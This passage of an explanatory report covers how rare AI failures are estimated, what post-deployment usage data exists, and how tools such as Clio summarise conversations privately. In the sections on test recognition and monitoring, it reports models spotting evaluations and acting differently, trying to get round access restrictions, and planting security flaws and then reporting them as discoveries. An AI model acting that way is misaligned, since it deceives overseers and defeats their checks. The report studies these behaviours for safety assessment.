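The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Drug safety specialists use the same rule. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for estimating the highest plausible risk of a side effect that no trial patient had.

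The table applies the rule to a model that handles a billion conversations a day.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that bound | Chance that the tests would reveal a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 95% |

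If a model handles a billion conversations a day, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations would happen 1,000 times a day, yet 10,000 tests would have only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Even if those tests found no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit would be about 300,000 failures a day.

The rule of three assumes that testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to check how thoroughly a trial monitored side effects before trusting a count of zero. If the program that grades a model's answers catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

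Developers can learn more from a small test by asking the same question many times. A jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, may fail at first but succeed once in 1,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this probability, p, for each prompt in a test set and converted it into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

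which rises with p. Let n mean that one prompt in n scores at least ψ. For the highest scores, ψ rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. The team fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to forecast the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts about dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability.

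That result is useful, but it covers a 100-fold increase in scale, while going from 10,000 tests to a billion conversations is a 100,000-fold increase. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution.

### Test prompts are not a random sample

The 3/n rule also depends on that assumption, and ordinary safety tests don't meet it. Developers choose many prompts because they are difficult or because an earlier model failed on them, so a model may fail more often in tests than in ordinary use. But it may also fail in kinds of ordinary conversation that no tester thought to include. For example, ten thousand safe answers about explosives can't be used to set an upper limit on how often a model gives bad advice about ibuprofen.

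Test prompts also tend to resemble one another. Suppose a set of 10,000 consists of 100 scenarios, each in 100 different wordings. If failure depends only on the scenario, the developer has effectively run 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100 instead of 3 in 10,000.

Models can also often recognise a test, and may then behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests and 5.4% of the real conversations, apparently because the tests contained obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests for scheming and reward hacking, the model's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 1% to 27% of samples, depending on the type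 of test.

A model's written reasoning may understate how often it considers that it might be in a test. In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that the model was considering this possibility without writing it down.

Replayed conversations avoid most of these problems because real users wrote the prompts, but they still can't reveal very rare failures. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the limit of its experiments at behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, behaviour slightly rarer than that would occur almost 5,000 times a day.

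### Updates and new tools

A test result applies to the version of the model tested, with the tools and limits it had at the time. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that lets users send more prompts per hour. The model doesn't change, but agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now keep working, and people soon use them to steal trade secrets and destabilise a government.

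*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) also warns that combining a model with other tools can expand its abilities unpredictably. A developer can retest a model after updating it, though this takes time and money. But the developer may never learn that a software company has connected the pharmacy's assistant to patients' medical records.

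### Does the data come too late?

Post-deployment data can fill many of these gaps, but only after people have started using the model. For a sudden and irreversible harm, that may be too late. If a model helps someone make and release a pathogen, the first clear sign in the data could be the outbreak. More data would then improve the next risk assessment, but it wouldn't help the people already infected. Post-deployment data can help prevent such a harm only if it contains an earlier warning and someone can act on it in time.

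Failed attempts could provide such a warning. If each attempt to misuse a model succeeds independently with probability q, the average number of failures before the first success is

(1 − q)/q.

Developers see fewer near misses before the first successful attack when their safeguards are weak, which is when they most need the warning. If safeguards stop 99% of attempts, a developer can expect 99 failures before the first success, but if they stop only half, it can expect just one. An attacker can also spread attempts across several companies' models, so that no single developer sees the pattern.

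A model's own behaviour can also give early signs of risk. Before allowing employees to use Claude Mythos Preview as a coding agent, Anthropic tested it for 24 hours with about a dozen kinds of assessment, including a replay of a week of real internal coding requests. Staff found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour only later, while monitoring employees' use of the model.

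Monitoring showed, for example, that the model sometimes tried to get round restrictions on its access, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. Earlier versions occasionally planted security flaws in software they were supposed to check, then reported the flaws as real discoveries. Monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind in fewer than 1 in 500,000 responses. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 1.5 million clean responses to rule out a rate of 1 in 500,000. Anthropic also blamed the small number of people involved and the difficulty of simulating very long tasks.

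Warnings of this kind can change a risk assessment before a disaster. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 later in 2026, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. However, these incidents arose in testing, and a model that hid its behaviour well would leave fewer of them to find, before or after release.

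### Staged release and withdrawal

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. If the first stage covers three million conversations, a failure that occurs once in a million conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. It would cause about three cases on average during that stage, compared with 1,000 a day at full release. This works well for harms that society can absorb in small numbers, such as bad advice that a pharmacist can correct, but not for a harm so severe that even one case is unacceptable.

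The first users may also differ from later ones. Anthropic's outside partners reported no serious incidents with Mythos Preview, although monitoring inside the company had found troubling behaviour. Trusted partners are unlikely to attempt a cyberattack, so their good record is little evidence of what criminals will do. And developers can't learn from a small first stage what happens when thousands of businesses depend on the same model.

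A developer can instead vary the safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards removed and was for a few trusted partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including US and British government bodies, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. The US government learned of a jailbreak and, three days after release, barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

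A developer can therefore withdraw a widely used model within hours. But the public had already had Fable for three days, which could be long enough for an irreversible attack if the danger is real. In this case it probably wasn't, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models could find the same software flaws. The company restored access on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless requests more often.

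Anthropic objected that if governments recalled models over such narrow jailbreaks, almost all new releases would stop. It then began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Being able to withdraw a model helps only if people can agree quickly enough on when to do so. Governments can also restrict access earlier. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

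Withdrawing a model can itself cause systemic harm if hospitals and pharmacies that rely on it have no substitute. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers agree on fallback plans with customers and prepare milder measures, such as blocking particular users, limiting the number of requests or switching off a dangerous feature. They also warn that competition discourages caution, because a company that withdraws its model may lose customers to rivals. An automated system may also do damage before anyone decides which measure to use.

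None of these measures works well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. A developer can first offer such a model through its own service and publish the parameters later, but it cannot undo publication. It can ask hosting companies to remove the model, but it cannot delete copies on private machines. Stein and colleagues note that usage data from those machines would be hard to collect at scale, so the developer may not learn of the near misses or the attack. Users can also fine-tune the model to weaken its safeguards. The decision to publish an open-weight model therefore rests almost entirely on tests before release, including tests of versions with the safeguards removed.

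## What data exists after release, and who can see it?

Once a foundation model is in use, no single organisation can see both what people do with it and what happens to them afterwards. The companies that run the model or build products on it hold most of the records. Academics, journalists and regulators usually see only what those companies choose to share and what they can find out by other means.

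### Three kinds of data

Stein and colleagues divide post-deployment data into integration data, usage data, and incident and impact data. For each kind, they list figures that governments could request from companies, based on what regulators in other industries have found useful. The table shows eight of these figures.

| Data | Kind | What it can help reveal | Who usually holds it | Drawback or reason to withhold it |
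|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests from each sector | Integration | Heavy reliance on one model in a critical sector | Host | Could show rivals where there are gaps in the market |
| Requests from each region | Integration | Economic effects, by comparing regions that use AI more and less | Host | Could show rivals which regions to target |
| Minutes of downtime a month | Integration | Harm from outages as reliance grows | Host | Competition may already keep downtime low |
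| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Usage | How common sensitive uses are | Application provider | Could show rivals which uses are in demand |
| Tools the model can use, such as a web browser | Usage | How far the model could act by itself | Application provider | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised chats, shared with consent | Usage | Flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Application provider | Privacy, and people who agree to share may not be typical |
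| Refused requests and closed accounts | Incident and impact | The scale of misuse and how well safeguards work | Companies that enforce the rules | Could help attackers, and may reward companies for detecting less |
| Reports of incidents | Incident and impact | Failures that could happen again | Often people outside the companies | Cost, and disagreement about what counts as an incident |

If integration data showed that a few models screened CVs for most large employers, a regulator would know where to look for people whom every employer rejects. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) suggest that models used extensively in critical industries could be classed as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. They also point out that most governments did not know whether their own courts or utility companies used AI.

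The argument that downtime need not be reported because competition already keeps it low is only partly convincing. Each hospital can demand a reliable service for itself, but none pays the host to consider what would happen if ten neighbouring hospitals lost the service at once. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority already monitors the uptime of payment companies such as Visa.

The three kinds of data are much more informative together. Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of dangerous medical advice one year and 80 the next. If conversations about medicines also rose from 20 million to 40 million, the rate stayed at 2 reports per million. Usage data provides the number of conversations, and integration data could show whether most of the reports came from one badly built product.

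### What each company can see

Each company that handles the pharmacy customer's question about ibuprofen sees something different. The software company receives the question from the app and forwards it to the host. It can record the question and answer, possibly alongside the customer's earlier chats. It also knows the purpose of the request, because it designed the assistant for pharmacies. But it can't see how the same model answers in a competitor's product.

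The host handles requests from many software companies, so it is best placed to count them across products. It knows which business pays for each request, though not necessarily who typed the question. Stein and colleagues note that users and application providers often expect hosts to keep this traffic private, although hosts may process it anonymously for safety monitoring or commercial reasons.

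A developer may see very little of how its model is used if another company hosts it. Microsoft, for example, hosts Mistral's model Mistral Large on its own servers, so what Mistral learns about the model's use depends largely on what Microsoft shares. With ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider, so users' exchanges with the model stay within one company.

None of these companies can see what the customer does next. If she takes the tablets and ends up in hospital, the companies may never find out, and her doctor may never learn about the chat.

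This division of knowledge also makes it easy for companies to avoid responsibility. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Pratt and Tanjaya describe "finger-pointing" between companies because nobody has agreed who should document a model's effects. They suggest that application providers may be best placed to collect usage data, and developers to combine and publish it. That would work only if contracts and privacy rules allowed application providers to share the data with developers.

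### The gap left by open-weight models

Some use of open-weight models can be observed. A cloud company may offer the model as a service, or a software company may run it on rented servers. In both cases, an identifiable business processes the requests, and a regulator could ask it for usage figures.

The gap appears when people run the model on their own machines. If the pharmacy chain did this, the developer might see only one download. That download could serve a single hobbyist or a million customers, and people can pass on copies without downloading the model again. So the developer can't estimate exposure (how many people a fault could reach) or prevalence (the share of conversations in which the fault occurs).

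A clinic may run a model on its own computers mainly because no outside company can see how it is used or receive its patients' data, and a criminal may do so mainly to avoid being seen. If a hosted service reports less misuse than the year before, its safeguards may be working, or the people it was catching may have switched to a model on their own computers. The service can't tell which from its own records.

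Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence in late 2024 that anyone tracked how open models were used and shared that data. They also note that the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice called it an "open question" how to monitor such models without harming the businesses that build on them.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they make public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed in 89% of cases, and the companies could then dispute their scores.

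The average total was 41 out of 100. Companies earned 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact, compared with 69% for their acceptable use policies. They disclosed much more about the rules for their customers than about what those customers do. Six companies scored zero on usage data: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

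Six of the seven indicators in the Index's "impact" score cover integration: the main products that use the model, inside and outside the company, the number of users of the company's own products, the split between consumers and businesses, the largest business customers, and government contracts. The seventh covers an assessment of the model's benefits. A company could therefore get full marks for impact without publishing anything about people its model had harmed.

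Two companies that sell mainly to businesses scored highest on usage data, Writer with 100% and IBM with 80%. But Wan and colleagues also give a point to a developer that says it lacks a piece of information and names the organisation that has it. Both companies say they lack key information about how intensively their customers use their models and for what purposes. Some of their points may therefore be for acknowledging missing information that nobody has supplied.

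The average total rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The fall is an imprecise measure of the change in openness because the researchers rewrote the test and the mix of companies changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and some of the others became stricter. Still, some developers did stop publishing facts they had disclosed before. The 2025 edition was apparently still the most recent in November 2026, when *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cited it as evidence that companies had not improved.

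The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, looks more specifically at what happens after release. It asks whether developers

- share information about usage;
- enable and share research on the effects of their models, for instance on jobs and the environment;
- report incidents and violations of their policies;
- share the feedback they receive from users.

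Pratt and Tanjaya divided these practices into smaller steps and checked how many of 12 developers had taken each one by November 2024. More than half had disclosed money or staff for research into effects after release. That research needs usage data, but few developers reported overall usage statistics, and none had built tools for sharing activity logs with trusted outsiders.

According to the Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which drew on more than 150 documents and covered 13 organisations, the leading companies had made significant progress on sharing usage information by 2026, and the other developers had made less. The leading companies had made moderate progress on sharing information about incidents and policy violations, and the others had made little. Smith (2026) lists the 13 organisations in *Report on foundation model impacts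 released*. They include Microsoft, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not xAI.

The Partnership concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but does not know how often harms and serious incidents occur. Companies report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. An assessor can therefore learn a lot about a model's benefits and popularity but still be unable to estimate its risks.

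### What outsiders can use instead

Researchers who want to study real use have several sources, and each overrepresents some people or some kinds of conversation.

Company reports draw on the largest and most realistic samples. When Anthropic published its first Economic Index report, Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) observed that only AI providers could directly see what people did with their tools. The reports have since become more detailed. Anthropic (2026) linked the results of a user survey to usage data and described a system that samples conversations every day. But such a report covers only one company's users, who may differ from other companies' users, and the company decides which questions to ask.

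Public chat datasets let researchers read whole conversations and study whatever questions they choose. WildChat, a well-known example, contains about a million ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Its users knew that others might read their chats, and free access attracts people who want to experiment. Anthropic found that casual and creative use was more common in WildChat than among its own users.

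In other projects, people donate past conversations. This avoids people changing what they type because researchers are watching. A donor's history may also cover many months, which would help in studying slow changes in habits. But donors are volunteers, and they may leave out embarrassing conversations.

A simple formula shows how much this kind of selection can matter. Let p be the true share of conversations on some subject, a the chance that one of them ends up in the dataset, and b the chance for any other conversation. The share that a researcher can expect to see is

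p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b].

Suppose 5% of conversations are about health, and people share 20% of those but 40% of the rest. Health will then make up only 2.6% of the dataset, about half the true figure. Collecting ten times as many conversations in the same way won't correct this, because the error depends on the ratio of the two sharing rates, not on sample size.

Social media has the opposite bias, because people post what is strange or shocking. If a model gives a bizarre answer once in 10,000 conversations, and users post 1 in 100 of the bizarre answers but only 1 in 100,000 of the ordinary ones, about 9% of the posted conversations will be bizarre, roughly 900 times the true rate. Social media posts can reveal that a failure exists, sometimes before the developer notices, but they are a very poor guide to how often it occurs.

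Researchers can use surveys to reach people who don't use AI, who are missing from chat logs, and to ask about the consequences of using it. The US Census Bureau, for example, surveys businesses about their use of AI. But the answers depend on respondents' memory, honesty and knowledge. A pharmacy manager may not know which model the pharmacy's AI assistant runs on, and an employee who uses a chatbot against company rules has a reason to deny it. People who don't reply may also differ from those who do.

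Web traffic figures are quick to obtain and don't depend on anyone's memory. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that chatgpt.com had 3.7 billion visits in January 2025, and Pratt and Tanjaya list it as the 13th most viewed domain on the internet. But visit counts don't show what people asked, and they exclude the use of models inside other products, such as Gemini in Google Search.

Most of these sources show people chatting with a well-known product better than they show businesses using a model behind the scenes. The pharmacy's assistant would probably appear only in a survey, and only if the manager knew what the software company had bought. Researchers who rely on these sources will therefore learn much less about dependence on a shared model than about consumer habits.

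### The Anthropic Insights pilot

In August 2026, Anthropic published the results of an experiment in giving outsiders more access. Three groups designed their own studies of Claude conversations: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outside researchers.

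The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was seeking, and Claude answered them for each conversation in the sample. Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), then grouped the answers into categories and dropped any category with too few conversations or accounts. The researchers saw only descriptions of the remaining categories and the number of conversations in each, not the conversations themselves.

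According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Stanford and Oxford each had a sample of about 250,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service, and METR had about 250,000 from Claude Code, a tool for programmers. All the conversations date from April and May 2026 and involve people on Free, Pro or Max plans. Anthropic excluded its Team and Enterprise customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API, the connection other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

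Stanford studied how people share work with Claude and found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks. Consequential work was most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial matters. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted what Claude produced. Misunderstandings and other friction were common but often useful, because they made people clarify what they wanted.

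The Stanford finding is relevant to systemic risk because it suggests that a fault in Claude could affect many important decisions. Users who rework an answer may catch some mistakes, but the Stanford group also found that people differed in how much of Claude's output they understood.

**Oxford** studied how people feel while using Claude. Users tended to feel positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They were more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric, and seemed satisfied when it simply helped. The relationships between states such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment closely resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

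These are correlations, and the influence could run either way, since a cheerful user may prompt a warmer reply. Claude also judged both variables in each correlation from the same text. Anthropic had checked how accurately its tool identified the topic of a conversation, but that check did not cover its judgements of users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

METR estimated how much time coding agents save by comparing the time people spent on each task with Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. Early results suggested that newer models saved considerably more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

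Claude's guesses could correlate with the true times and still be wrong on average. If it always guessed double the true time, the correlation would be perfect, but a task that AI had made twice as fast would appear four times as fast. The comparison between models is more reliable, because an error that affected all of them equally would cancel out. METR and Oxford were still writing up their work when Anthropic announced these findings, so both sets of results were preliminary.

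METR's proposal resembled a study that Anthropic had carried out, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Two teams working on similar questions can check each other's interpretation of the results, but they are less able to check the data, since both depend on Anthropic's records.

Anthropic's contracts let it review the work for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise it had no say over the findings, and the researchers could publish results that were inconvenient for the company. Before handing over the data, Anthropic's staff checked every category, altered or removed those that described how users had got round safeguards, and told the researchers why. This affected 4.3% of the conversations they reviewed for Stanford, 3.9% for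 Oxford and 3.0% for METR. The staff also withdrew all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they strongly suspected that its wording had produced misleading categories. Later they asked the researchers to correct parts of their description of the method.

Badly worded questions were a wider problem. Anthropic's own teams refine their questions over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews would have made that impractical for the outside researchers, so they practised on WildChat, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on real Claude traffic, and nobody could read those conversations to find the errors.

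The design also limits what such studies can show about systemic risk. They exclude API customers, so they do not cover assistants like the pharmacy's. A failure that happens once in a million conversations has only a 22% chance of appearing in a sample of 250,000, and even if it appeared, the tool would probably drop its category for being too small. Each study took a separate random sample from one short period, so the researchers could not follow the same people long enough to see their skills or habits change.

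### Can anyone check what companies publish?

Critics of voluntary disclosure complain that companies publish only what they choose and that nobody else can confirm it. A company can mislead people without saying anything false, by leaving out an awkward result. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that AI companies' analyses often address the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. Stein and colleagues add that governments relying on goodwill may get most of their information from the most cooperative companies, which may not be the ones they most need to know about.

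The Anthropic pilot addresses only part of the complaint. Outsiders chose the questions, and Anthropic released the resulting data for anyone to reanalyse. But the company chose the partners, partly because it already knew and trusted them, and it also drew the samples and ran the tool. The researchers had to trust that the samples were representative and that Claude had sorted the conversations properly. A team at Imperial College London audited the data for privacy but not for accuracy. An independent auditor could check the sampling and the sorting by reading a small random sample of conversations, but would then see users' private messages.

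Privacy is a strong reason not to hand over raw conversations. People ask chatbots about debts, illnesses and failing relationships, and removing names doesn't always hide who they are. Stein and Dunlop also warn that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom. There is less reason to withhold the number of requests from each sector or the minutes of downtime on privacy grounds, since such statistics usually contain no personal information, as Stein and colleagues point out.

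Companies have commercial reasons to keep those totals private. A rival that knew which industries were buying a model could target its sales accordingly. Disclosure can also attract lawsuits or unwelcome attention from investors. But disclosure that harms a company does not always harm society, and Stein and colleagues note that making some of this information public could promote useful competition.

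A similar dispute has arisen over outside experts who test models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. The following month, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory could take its secrets to another. Another person told Reuters that information a company considers a trade secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic's right to remove confidential information from usage studies could cause the same conflict, although the redactions it reported in the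 pilot were about ways to get around its safeguards.

As a compromise, companies could give sensitive figures to a public body in confidence. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from card companies and publishes statistics from it. It can also compel businesses to answer its surveys under the Digital Economy Act 2017. A similar arrangement for AI would let officials compare several companies and spot dependence that no single company can see.

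Secrecy also has drawbacks. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety when governments have promised companies full confidentiality for this kind of monitoring. The Partnership on AI is concerned that recent laws and voluntary commitments already rely too heavily on private disclosure. If only a regulator sees the figures, a hospital choosing a supplier can't find out how many neighbouring hospitals depend on the same model.

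## How can millions of private conversations be summarised?

Nobody can read millions of conversations, and the people who had them expect privacy. AI companies therefore use language models to read the conversations, and publish only descriptions of large groups of them. The best-documented tool is Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights. Google's Urania produces similar summaries with a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but they lose more detail.

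### How Clio works

Suppose a woman writes to Claude: "My mum Margaret is 71 and Dr Hughes at Mill Lane has put her on ramipril. Can she take ibuprofen for her knee?" Claude answers, she asks about paracetamol instead, and the conversation ends.

In *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), analysts usually sample conversations at random, but they can also have a model screen them with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US elections, for example, they selected conversations related to American politics.

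Clio starts by extracting attributes, or "facets", from each conversation. A simple program can extract some of them, such as the number of messages. For others, a small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) answers a question about the conversation, such as what the user wanted. It must answer in no more than two sentences and leave out names, places and other identifying details. The woman's conversation might become "explain whether an older relative can take a common painkiller with blood-pressure medication".

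Another model then turns this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby positions. A question about taking cold medicine with antidepressants would be close to the woman's question, and a request to fix a computer program would be far away.

Next, an algorithm called k-means sorts the summaries into k groups, or clusters. It places k centres among the summaries and repeats two steps. It assigns each summary to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average position of its summaries. Each step lowers the total squared distance

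Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²,

or leaves it unchanged, where xᵢ is the position of summary i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster. The algorithm stops when the clusters no longer change. Anthropic may use thousands of clusters, but it keeps the exact number secret, because people could use it to work out how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and a title of at most ten words. It first reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest ones outside it, so that the title reflects what sets the cluster apart. The woman's cluster might be called "Check whether medicines can be taken together".

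Thousands of titles are still too many to browse, so Clio builds a hierarchy. It groups related clusters into batches of about 40, and Claude proposes broader categories for each batch. Claude then merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best category and renames the categories to fit their contents. Clio repeats this until only a few categories remain at the top. With 1,000 clusters and three levels, it might produce 100 middle categories and 10 top ones. Clio could count the woman's conversation under "Answer questions about medicines" and, above that, "Give health advice".

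An analyst can browse the clusters as a map or a tree, and see how large each one is or how many of its conversations are in Spanish. But the clusters show what people asked, not whether Claude answered correctly. If Claude had missed a dangerous drug interaction, the woman's conversation would be in the same cluster as thousands of harmless ones. To find such errors, the analyst would have to add a question about the answer's quality, and Claude might not notice its own mistake.

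Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. Summarising individual conversations accounted for $45 of this. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a large developer not to study how people use its models.

### Four layers of privacy

Anthropic wanted Clio's results to protect small groups as well as individuals, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 employees. Clio has four safeguards:

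- The model that summarises each conversation must leave out private information.
- Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
- The model that names each cluster must also leave out private information.
- Another model reads the finished descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Counting accounts matters because one person might have hundreds of conversations about the same illness. In an Anthropic video quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, a speaker says the goal is for every cluster to represent at least 1,000 users.

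To test the safeguards, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the privacy of 5,000 real conversations and of what Clio produced from them. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% in the first summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions contained such information.

The rating model was 98% accurate on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. But finding no leaks is weaker evidence than the figure of 5,000 suggests, because there are far fewer clusters than conversations. By the 3/n rule, finding no leaks in 100 descriptions would be compatible with a leak rate of 3%. The test also used ordinary conversations, so it did not measure how well the safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

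### How accurate are the summaries?

To check Clio's accuracy, the team needed conversations with known topics. Staff chose 20 broad categories, then Claude invented narrower topics and wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language.

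Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs. This figure is more relevant to risk assessment. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude was evasive about these subjects, both when writing and when sorting the conversations, and that some categories overlapped.

Neither figure measures Clio's accuracy on real conversations. Claude wrote the test conversations to fit particular topics, and they may have been easier for Claude to sort than messages full of slang, sarcasm and half-finished thoughts. In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered more than one topic, yet Clio puts each conversation in a single cluster. In the test, Clio also had the correct list of 20 categories to choose from, but no one has such a list for real conversations.

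Even when overall accuracy is high, there can also be large errors about rare topics. Suppose Clio misplaces 6% of conversations and spreads them evenly over 19 wrong categories. A topic that accounts for 0.1% of all conversations would then gain about another 0.3% of the total and look about four times as common as it is. An analyst can correct for this only by estimating the error rates on real data.

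Staff checked some real conversations by hand. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and most of the errors left out part of a long conversation. They also reviewed 5,904 conversations that Clio had assigned to clusters and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. These checks are better evidence than the synthetic test, but they cover only topics.

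Questions about behaviour can produce misleading clusters. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing went wrong. The instructions for naming clusters also slightly favour titles that clearly describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance can end up labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same conversations will also produce different clusters. Anthropic advises researchers to let Claude answer that nothing was notable, and not to treat cluster sizes as measures of how common a harm is. To measure prevalence, it recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, then using clusters to understand what each contains.

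### Differential privacy

Clio's safeguards work only if the models follow their instructions. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Removing the woman's conversation from the data would barely change the probability of any possible result.

Let D be a collection of conversations, and let D′ be the same collection with one conversation added or removed. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

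Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

for every such pair and every set E of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more protection. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, removing a conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.1. With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and with ε = 10 it is about 22,000. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman's conversation is in the data. The published result can raise that to at most 73% at ε = 1, but at ε = 10 it could make the neighbour almost certain.

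The simplest way to get this protection is to add random noise to a count. If c conversations are about combining medicines, the analyst publishes c + x, where x is a random whole number. The probability of each value of x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|), so the probability of publishing any figure y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − c|). One extra conversation changes c by at most 1, so it changes |y − c| by at most 1 and the probability of publishing y by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

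At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. That makes little difference to a count of 2,000, but it makes a count of 3 meaningless.

When an analyst publishes several results from the same data, the results' privacy budgets add up. But further work on a published result can't weaken the privacy guarantee unless it uses the original data again. A language model that sees only the noisy results can therefore write about them freely.

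### What Urania gains and loses

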